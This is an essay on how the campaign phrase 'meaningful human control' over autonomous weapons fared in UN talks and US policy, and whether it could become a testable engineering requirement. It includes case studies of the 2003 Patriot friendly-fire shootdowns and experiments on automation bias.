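# Meaningful human control between weapons campaigning and AI safety research

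## Human control of weapons and the test for a technical problem

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep real, informed control over a machine's use of force. The British NGO Article 36 coined the phrase for weapons that choose their own targets, and later writers extended it to other autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars. Around 2015 it also entered AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. Diplomats have argued over the phrase for more than a decade. It is less clear whether engineers could ever apply it in their work, which is the question here.

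*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, Article 36's November 2013 memorandum for diplomats in Geneva, describes an operator at a console with a lamp and a button marked "fire". When the lamp comes on, the operator presses the button and a weapon somewhere shoots. The operator has no camera feed or map and doesn't know what makes the lamp light up. Does this person control the weapon?

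The operator controls the weapon in a thin sense, because it doesn't fire unless the operator presses the button. But the operator never has a reason to hold back, and if the lamp lights up for a school bus, the operator presses just as for a tank. A wire soldered across the button would make the weapon fire on exactly the same occasions. Unlike the wire, the operator can stop pressing altogether, but that amounts to switching the weapon off.

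### Weapons, loops and attacks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on an international definition, but this one is common. Nearly the same wording appears in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, and in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

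The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The US Navy first installed one in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it automatically searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, fires at 4,500 rounds a minute and checks whether it has made a kill. It therefore performs all of what Article 36 (2016) called the critical functions, which are identifying and selecting targets and applying force to them. Autonomy in other functions, such as navigation, doesn't make a weapon an autonomous weapon system. The definition doesn't require AI, and by the ICRC's reading even a landmine qualifies, because it goes off in response to what its sensor detects. The American directive, however, excludes mines.

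Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role in terms of a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. A Phalanx crew is on the loop because the gun engages by itself and the crew can cancel or suspend the engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A weapon with nobody in either position is fully autonomous.

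The same machine can change category when its owner changes the rules. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, describes the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The Pentagon's wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, and Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to warn against a hasty one.

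The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person acts but not what that person knows. On a plain reading, the operator with the lamp is in the loop, since the weapon cannot fire unless the operator presses the button, while the Phalanx crew is only on the loop. Yet the crew probably has far more control, because it knows where the ship is and what else is in the sky, and it can stop a particular engagement for a reason.

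The law of war attaches its duties to the attack, a smaller unit than the weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose their means with care for civilians, and call off the attack in certain circumstances. The campaign group Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, so that a machine could not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgment.

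It then matters a good deal where one attack ends. If a crew sets a Phalanx to automatic and the gun shoots down two missiles ten minutes apart, the ICRC would count two attacks, both of which began when the crew switched the gun on. Others could count one, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ. If the ICRC is right, the user has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is feasible only with tight limits on targets, area and time. Article 36 feared that "an attack" could come to cover a long operation across a wide area. One judgment at the start would then satisfy the law, reducing the duty to judge to almost nothing.

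### Where states argue about it

The main forum for these arguments has been the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It consists of a framework treaty from 1980 and, so far, five protocols on particular weapons and hazards. One of them banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 member states in July 2023, and any of them may propose a new protocol. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a decision passes if no state formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity because a state can join a consensus and still put its reservations on record, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. In practice, every member still has a veto, although no explicit rule requires consensus. According to *Majorities, Not Consensus*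 (2021), a policy brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, the delegates of 1980 adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and members have kept to that practice. Because of the veto, supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated their treaties outside the CCW.

### Campaigners and researchers around 2015

The weapons campaigners wanted new laws. Article 36, a founding member of the NGO coalition Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, proposed both a legal obligation to ensure meaningful human control and a prohibition on using systems that lacked it (Article 36, 2013). For campaigners with this aim, success means a treaty that states sign and obey.

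AI safety researchers, many of them computer scientists, worried that an AI system might pursue something its designers never intended. They wanted algorithms, proofs or experiments that would make this less likely, which a treaty could not supply. The two groups overlapped a little. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, profiled a project on autonomous weapons funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, through a programme of AI safety grants. According to the project's abstract, the content of meaningful human control "was left open", which was useful for policy but left scholars and practitioners asking for more.

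Campaigners can accept a loosely defined phrase such as "meaningful human control", and may even prefer one, because governments that disagree about the details can all endorse it and argue about them later. But an engineer given the same phrase as a specification would not know what to build.

### Accidents and misuse

Safety researchers also divide harms into accidents and misuse, a division that fits weapons poorly. An accident is a harm that the people who built and run a system did not intend, while misuse is a harm that somebody did intend, with the system doing what that person wanted. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian because its camera missed her has caused an accident, whereas an owner who steers it into her has misused it. The safety agendas of the time dealt mostly with accidents.

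Part of weapons policy fits reasonably well under accident prevention. One stated purpose of the US directive is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But the Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys and enemy cyber-attacks as causes of failure, as well as coding errors and lost communications. If an enemy tricks a weapon into hitting a clinic, the same event is an accident for the weapon's commander and misuse by the enemy.

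A more basic problem is that weapons are meant to cause harm. A death caused by a delivery robot suggests that something went wrong, but we can infer very little from a death caused by a gun until we know who died and on whose judgment.

Sensor-fused munitions show that classifying a harm as accident or misuse can leave the moral question unanswered. Such a munition searches an area chosen by a commander and strikes the first object that matches a profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. If the munition hits a bus, the sensor has worked as designed, but the commander meant to hit tanks. The American definition would class this as an unintended engagement, and therefore an accident. A campaigner would reply that the fault lay in the earlier, deliberate choice to fire this weapon into an area with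 buses in it. That choice was not misuse in the ordinary sense either, since nobody wanted the bus destroyed.

Some objections would also apply to a weapon that never made mistakes. Article 36 appealed to a public sense that giving machines the power to kill people crosses a moral line, and lowering the error rate would not resolve that objection. Research on accidents could therefore address only some of the campaigners' concerns.

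### The test

The nine cases that follow all face the same test. It is this reference's own, and neither the campaigners nor the safety researchers proposed it. A phrase has become a technical problem when it meets four conditions:

1. Someone has specified the thing that is to be under control.
2. There is a way to measure the control.
3. A second team can reproduce a failure.
4. Rival methods can compete on the same measure.

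Braking distance meets all four. Suppose a rule requires that a car travelling at 100 km/h on dry, level asphalt stop within 70 metres of the moment the driver presses the pedal. (The figures are illustrative.) The thing under control is the car's motion between pedal and standstill, in stated conditions. The measure is a distance in metres. For a speed *v*, a lag *t* before the brakes bite and a steady deceleration *a*, it comes to

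*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 100 km/h, *v* is 27.8 metres per second. A lag of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s² give 8.3 + 55.1, or about 63 metres, and the car passes. If ten hard stops in a row overheat the brakes and reduce the deceleration to 6 m/s², the distance grows to about 73 metres and the car fails. Testers at any track can repeat the ten stops and check for the same failure. Two brake-pad makers can fit their products to the same car and see which stops it sooner after the tenth stop.

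The number 70 in the rule is still a value judgment. Engineers can work out the drawbacks of a limit of 60, but somebody else has to decide whether the lives saved justify them. The test therefore allows a phrase to have moral content, but it requires that people who disagree about the morals could still agree on whether a given car complied with the rule.

A legal phrase can fail the test and still be useful in law. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the law of war has long worked with undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Official weapons policy includes some requirements that pass the test and others that seem to fail it. The US directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask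 the operator. Testers could check this on a test range. The directive also says that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level for every context, so it is hard to see how a weapon could fail that requirement on a test range.

When diplomats first took up meaningful human control, the idea did not clearly meet the first condition. UNIDIR printed the phrase with a blank after it to ask what humans should control. Possible answers included the weapon, its critical functions and the individual attack. Article 36 had chosen the attack, but other people were already repeating the phrase without that part, and the boundaries of an attack are disputed.

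A good test of human control would mix false signals with real ones and compare how often the operator presses for each. The operator with the lamp presses equally often for both, so the difference is zero, which seems about right. This is a better measure than the share of shots that a person approved, on which the same operator scores 100 per cent. It would still capture only part of what the campaigners wanted, since it leaves out who is accountable for a wrong shot.

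## Article 36 and the UN weapons talks, 2013 to 2016

Article 36 arrived at the phrase "meaningful human control" through a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a junior defence minister, promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. His ministry had been less strict in a 2011 doctrine note, which described a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who then authorises the attack. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. It called this "entirely legal", provided the system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

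Article 36's *Killer Robots*, an April 2013 paper on British policy, put the two statements side by side. They are compatible if "human control" means only that somebody launched the drone and set its mission, but the minister's promise would then be nearly worthless. Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that involved.

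Article 36 proposed three requirements for meaningful human control and left room for more. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a specific object has been suggested as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects in that place. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 accepted that one attack might include several target objects, but held that control would stop being meaningful once a machine went through multiple attacks that each needed fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

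### The argument in steps

Article 36 developed the case in two memorandums for CCW diplomats, in November 2013 and May 2014. Together with the April paper, they give this argument:

1. Force with no human control behind it is unacceptable. Article 36 expected no state to defend a weapon that roamed at will, killing people without reporting back.
2. A person's presence is not control. The operator who presses a button whenever a lamp lights up is in the loop and decides nothing.
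3. Nor is it enough that someone set the mission, since even the most independent weapon would have a person choose some of its parameters.
4. Acceptable control therefore starts somewhere above the button press and the mission order. The bare words "human control" don't show where, so they need an adjective.
5. The law of war requires commanders to make legal judgments about individual attacks, so that is the level at which they need control.
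6. No existing rule states this requirement. States should write it into law and prohibit weapons that cannot meet it.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, partly because they establish only that there is a line and leave its location open. The British government rejected the last step. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, said in March 2013 that existing law was sufficient and that Britain had no plans to call for a ban. His position raises the fair question of what a further requirement would add if a machine could follow the existing rules correctly.

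Article 36 thought that the ministry had misunderstood what following the rules means. The doctrine note treated distinction (telling civilians from combatants) and proportionality as problems that would be "difficult for a machine to solve", as if they had solutions. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. No formula determines when harm is excessive, and lawyers and governments disagree about which harms and advantages count, so in the end a person makes a moral judgment. Article 36 also held that the law has force because people choose to comply when they could do otherwise. On this view, a machine that always reached the same verdict as a good commander would still lack the choice that the law depends on.

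If Article 36 was right about this, part of its demand lies outside engineering, because no improvement in software would satisfy it. Good engineering would still be necessary, since a commander's judgment only counts if the display shows the right information and the abort command arrives in time.

### A phrase left open on purpose

Article 36 gave diplomats in Geneva a less detailed account of meaningful human control than it had given before. Neither of its memoranda to them repeats the three requirements as a list. In November 2013 it raised questions instead, such as how far computer programming can count as a form of human control. It explained why in *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, its memorandum for the first CCW expert meeting on the subject, in May 2014. Article 36 argued that before working through the details, states should accept the principle that human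 control is necessary, that it must be "meaningful not formulaic", and that it applies to individual attacks. A few weeks earlier, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had similarly recommended that states decide, before anyone deployed such weapons, that humans would keep meaningful control over each decision to launch a deadly attack.

Article 36 was also open to other wording. It listed "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as alternatives to "meaningful", and allowed "human judgement" or "human involvement" in place of "human control".

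According to UNIDIR, many states at the May 2014 meeting welcomed meaningful human control as a useful basis for discussion, while others said that it needed more study. UNIDIR attributed the phrase's appeal to its common language, which governments and the public could use without technical knowledge, and to a goal that states might share whatever they thought of the technology. The phrase also didn't depend on predictions about robotics, which tend to become outdated.

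A state commits itself to very little by welcoming a phrase as a basis for discussion. UNIDIR named no government that had adopted "meaningful human control" as policy. It cited two national policies. Britain's promised "human control", without "meaningful", and America's promised "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Netherlands and Switzerland sponsored UNIDIR's project on autonomous weapons, which shows interest in the subject but not a position on the wording. When states met again in April 2015, they still had no agreed definition. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes more recent British defence doctrine that promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry that had provoked the phrase thus eventually adopted it, though "context-appropriate" leaves the amount of involvement open.

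Because the phrase "meaningful human control" was left open, two governments could endorse it and mean incompatible things. UNIDIR described one reading in which an operator monitors the weapon and makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target. In another reading, designers exercise the control in advance by building a system that behaves reliably, and nobody needs to approve each target. The same weapon can fail under one reading and pass under the other, so nobody could test whether a weapon was under meaningful human control until someone chose a reading.

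UNIDIR listed some of the parameters a tester would look at, including the weapon's function, the area and time in which it operates, whether it moves, whether it targets people or objects, and how predictable it is. Time limits have precedents in law, such as a 1907 Hague convention that restricts how long unanchored sea mines can stay active. But UNIDIR noted that a user might easily get round such a limit, because a weapon that must stop after an hour could switch itself on again, and that a weapon out of radio contact would be hard to check. It also distinguished predictable actions from predictable results. A missile may do exactly what its programmers expect and still have a surprising effect because of what is next to the target.

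The same paper considered a rival framework, much closer to an engineering problem, in which states would ask only how predictably a weapon complies with the existing law of war. Testers could, at least in theory, measure this before deployment and compare it with the record of human soldiers. UNIDIR had doubts because test conditions might not match the battlefield, commanders might modify their weapons, and somebody would have to decide what rate of unlawful strikes was tolerable. The approach also assumes that existing law already captures every ethical concern.

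UNIDIR concluded that any new norm would have to come from a mainly social and political process, and that meaningful human control offered a way to discuss the problem but did not solve it. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who wrote another paper on the phrase with Heather Roff in 2016, took part in a meeting that informed UNIDIR's analysis, so the analysis was not entirely independent of Article 36. UNIDIR's conclusion suggests that people working with the phrase did not yet regard it as a specification.

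### The American wording

The United States had published its own wording five months before Article 36's paper. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "designed to allow" commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 edition changed one word of this requirement, from "shall" to "will".

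In the Department of Defense text, the phrase "designed to allow" places the duty on the people who build and buy the weapon. A weapon complies if its design allows for human judgment, even if nobody exercises it in a particular attack. A separate clause requires users to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Under Article 36's wording, an attack is unacceptable unless someone exercises control over it.

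The American phrase "appropriate levels" is closer to "meaningful" than it looks. The American mission to the UN described the phrase's vagueness as deliberate in 2016, according to Just Security. Article 36 had also been vague on purpose, and its list of acceptable adjectives included "appropriate". Still, "meaningful" suggests a minimum, whereas an appropriate level might be very low in some settings.

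UNIDIR considered "control" more precise and "judgment" more passive. A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon and then have no further influence on events. But the two terms overlap, because Article 36 counted limits that a commander sets before launch, such as the size of the search area, as a form of control.

The two wordings differ most in what people must judge or control. The American text refers to "the use of force", which could be one shot or a week of operations. Article 36 specified individual attacks. Lawyers dispute where an attack ends, but the phrase at least rules out a single judgment at the start of a war.

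Article 36 wanted international law to prohibit weapons that lacked meaningful human control, whereas the directive sets up an approval procedure inside one government department, which can rewrite the directive. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before fielding. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, which seems to include guns like the Phalanx.

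The directive deals more with engineering than its central phrase suggests. Under the 2023 edition, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that doesn't involve AI. The under secretary and the department's chief AI officer must also write testable requirements for the department's AI ethics principles, one of which is that people can disengage a system that doesn't behave as intended. Neither task includes deciding how much human judgment is appropriate.

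The department reissued the directive in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the new edition "a clarification, not a major change". In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would write the phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require weapons to have supervision by an operator, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that allow manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. An inspector could check for most of these, although "adequate" would still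 need a definition. The inspection would show whether the operator had the means to judge, but it would take a different test to show whether the operator used them or simply pressed the button whenever prompted.

### A standard that condemns the catapult

In March 2015, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to supply the missing definition in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a definition, the phrase might be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that shifted the argument to what "meaningful" meant, and at worst would lead governments into bad policy.

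Horowitz and Scharre found two camps among people who used the term "meaningful human control". Some treated it as a design principle that helps weapons comply with the existing law of war. Others wanted a new rule on a par with proportionality, so that a weapon could meet every existing requirement and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre didn't choose between the two, but they identified three worries that a new rule might address: that nobody would be accountable when a weapon malfunctioned and hit the wrong target, that people would hand moral decisions to machines, and that a weapon might be lawful when it worked but cause enormous damage when it failed.

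Their method was to look at how people control weapons now and extract what the cases have in common. A fighter pilot may have seconds to fire at an aircraft that is beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile. A soldier entering a room has a fraction of a second, and relies on decisions that commanders made earlier. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles without a button press for each target. Horowitz and Scharre thought that people had meaningful control in all these cases, and they proposed three components:

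1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so as to ensure effective control.

The operator with the lamp fails the first two requirements. The third would be the most familiar to an engineer because it covers design, testing and training, but it is circular, since it explains control in terms of "effective control". The second is more useful because it ties the amount of information to a purpose, but lawyers then have to judge whether the amount is enough. A designer would have to know what the law requires in a given attack before deciding whether a display shows enough, and proportionality has no fixed threshold.

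Horowitz and Scharre directed their warning about past practice at the minimum standards that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts with no connection to the Red Cross, had issued at the May 2014 meeting. The standards required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, be able to react to any change since the planning stage, and have a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A standard that weapons have rarely or never met would rule out arms that states already accept, including some that make civilian casualties less likely. It also wouldn't identify what is new about autonomy, and states would be unlikely to adopt it.

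This is a good objection to ICRAC's standards. It applies less to Article 36's information standard, which asked only for "adequate" information, as Horowitz and Scharre preferred. Article 36's demand for a positive action by an operator is more open to the objection. If an attack begins when a Phalanx in automatic mode opens fire, no operator starts it, and a gun that navies have used for decades fails the requirement. The gun meets the requirement if the attack begins when the crew switches it on, as the ICRC holds.

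Campaigners had published most of their answer to the appeal to past practice ten months before the primer. Article 36 also wanted to start from existing weapons, but it did not assume that people controlled them well. It asked states to explain in detail how they controlled them. Neither the makers nor the owners of sensor-fused munitions had published which civilian objects might match the target profile, or what tests they had run. Without that information, Article 36 found it hard to accept that states were fully implementing even the existing law.

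Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, is an example of a weapon whose acceptance depended on the setting. It searches with radar, compares what it finds with a stored target signature, and destroys itself if nothing matches. Its users can confine the search to a designated area. Citing work by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Article 36 noted that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan still required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, and that Brimstone gained extra mechanisms for human oversight.

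Article 36 also feared that a standard drawn from current practice would loosen as practice changed, and that better sensors would become an excuse for wider areas and longer flights. Campaigners could add that armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them, so long use doesn't show that a weapon is acceptable. But the practical half of the warning remains unanswered, because in a forum where any member can block a decision, a definition that outlawed equipment in 30 arsenals would not be adopted.

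### A radar hunter under both wordings

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It homes in on radar emissions. Suppose a commander sends a similar weapon into a square 20 kilometres on a side, with two hours of flight. The previous evening, intelligence placed two mobile air-defence radars somewhere in the square. After 80 minutes one of them switches on, the weapon recognises the signal, and it dives. By then the radar's crew has parked beside a clinic. (The scenario and its figures are invented.)

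Under Article 36's wording, the commander probably lacked meaningful human control because the information requirement was not met. The commander knew that the weapon would select an object whose signal matched, but not where that object would be or what the explosion would do there. The launch was a positive action, at least if the attack began there, and a known person can answer for it. Under the law Article 36 wanted, using the weapon this way would still be illegal, even if the radar had stopped in an empty field.

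The American wording leads to a different result. Just Security considers the Harpy arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Because the weapon is neither defensive nor supervised, none of the exemptions applies, and an American version would need both rounds of senior approval. But nothing in the policy sentence rules out that approval. The commander exercised judgment over the type of target, the square and the two hours, and the weapon stayed within those limits. The Department of Defense text does not require anyone to see the target's surroundings at the moment of impact. The commander would still have to take precautions under the law of war, and a court might find the strike on the radar unlawful, but the weapon itself would remain permissible.

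Approval might not be necessary. A weapon that engages only a "specific target group" selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. Just Security points out that the Pentagon has not said how tightly bound such a group must be, and asks whether a tank formation still qualifies once it has scattered. It is also unclear whether two radars that someone saw the night before would qualify.

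Suppose instead that the square were two kilometres on a side and the flight lasted ten minutes, over a site that the commander had just seen in a reconnaissance image. Article 36 accepted that with a small, fixed area and a short time a commander should know what else the weapon might hit, so its verdict would probably change to acceptable. The American verdict would not change. The first mission covers 400 square kilometres for 120 minutes and the second covers 4 square kilometres for 10 minutes, a 1,200-fold difference in area multiplied by time. Article 36's verdict would change somewhere in that range, but its papers give no figure. Engineers could estimate how often a commander's picture of an area at launch is still correct at impact, for a given size and delay, but states would have to decide what rate is acceptable.

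## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and studies of automation bias

Ten years before Article 36 described its imaginary operator, who fires whenever a lamp lights up, US Army crews were in a similar position operating the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot shot down two friendly jets and killed three aircrew, both times with people at the controls. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had warned of such accidents, and well before 2015 they were measuring the underlying problem in experiments.

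### One minute to decide

The Patriot has two operating modes, as explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards a nearby air base. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. The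 battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired and killed both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

The Patriot crew could have held fire. The British board of inquiry thought that if they had, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But nearly all the information they had supported the computer's label. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its own crew didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft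 also used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes. It also criticised the training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did little to teach them to recognise false alarms.

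The crew's training encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. But a very sceptical crew with the same display and the same minute to decide might also have fired, because it had so little to check the label against. On the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew was in the loop and made a decision, but it lacked the information to make a good one.

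### An order that meant "fire"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Units left the Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone readied a launcher. According to Hawley, this extra human step contributed to the next shootdown.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach and, with no ballistic missile to find, locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

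An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Patriot operators can do. Hawley thought the recommendation reflected hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action (Ricks 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The director had more formal power than the operator with the lamp and could veto a launch beforehand or abort the missile afterward, but neither power helped because the director misunderstood what the machine would do next.

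There was nearly a third loss. On 25 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that the Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Almost a third of the alarms would have been false, even though the computer was right about 99.99 per cent of the aircraft. Crews who trusted each alarm because the system was so accurate overall would have overestimated the chance that it was real. Hawley counts 11 engagements in the war, two of them (18 per cent) against friendly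 jets.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley was less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. The general who asked for his help in 2004 had described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

For roughly 20 years, American air defence systems had operated under an earlier official phrase, a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, it had little effect on how the Army built or used the systems, and officials would say that a system complied when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. He had set out the dangers in a 1992 working paper. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went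 wrong.

*Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, traces the Patriot shootdowns and other military accidents to the way armed forces acquire and develop software, which suggests that a focus on operators may start too late in the process. Much of the British inquiry fits that explanation, since no operator chose the classification criteria. Hawley also complained that the Pentagon fixes detailed requirements at the start and then pushes ahead to deployment. But even if bad software caused the false alarms, commanders were relying on people to catch them, so it still matters how many a person can catch.

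### Choosing a missile on paper

Around the time of the Iraq war, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this for a different weapon. The US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. If a new target appeared, someone would have to choose which of up to 128 airborne missiles to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, they asked how much of that choice a computer should make.

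They used a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 5 it acts if a person approves, and at level 10 it does everything and ignores the person. The experiment compared level 1 with what the researchers called level 2, in which the computer recommended missiles. (By their own table, an aid that ranks three options looks closer to level 3.)

Sixty-four engineering undergraduates took part after about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz, which six others failed. Each received a paper grid of missiles and targets and circled the missile to redirect, once with the computer's ranking and once without it. For half the students, the briefing for the trial with the ranking included intelligence that the algorithm couldn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong. They could still find the right answer by combining the briefing with the grid.

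The ranking made students significantly faster, with a large effect (partial eta squared of 0.37), but not significantly more accurate overall. Students with a wrong recommendation made more errors than students with a right one (*p* = .024), but took no more or less time. The paper shows the errors in a chart of answer counts and gives no error rate in its text. The *p*-value also deserves some caution because it comes from a McNemar test, which is meant for paired answers, and the students with right and wrong recommendations appear to have been different people.

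Although the experiment was small, it influenced the design of the next prototype. Cummings and Guerlain automated, at level 7, the routine job of filtering out missiles that couldn't reach the target, and removed the computer's recommendations for the final choice. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) later treated such interface decisions as ethical, partly because they affect accountability.

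### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 primer on meaningful human control, later ran a much larger experiment with Lauren Kahn. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and the time limit was 7 or 10 seconds.

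In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the adviser was human or AI, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with some, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are overconfident. When given AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

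Switching is a poor measure of automation bias because it includes people who correctly accepted good advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, on a task where guessing would average 50 per cent. Someone who is more or less guessing should probably listen to a well-tested algorithm. The advice was wrong half the time, but nobody told the participants that.

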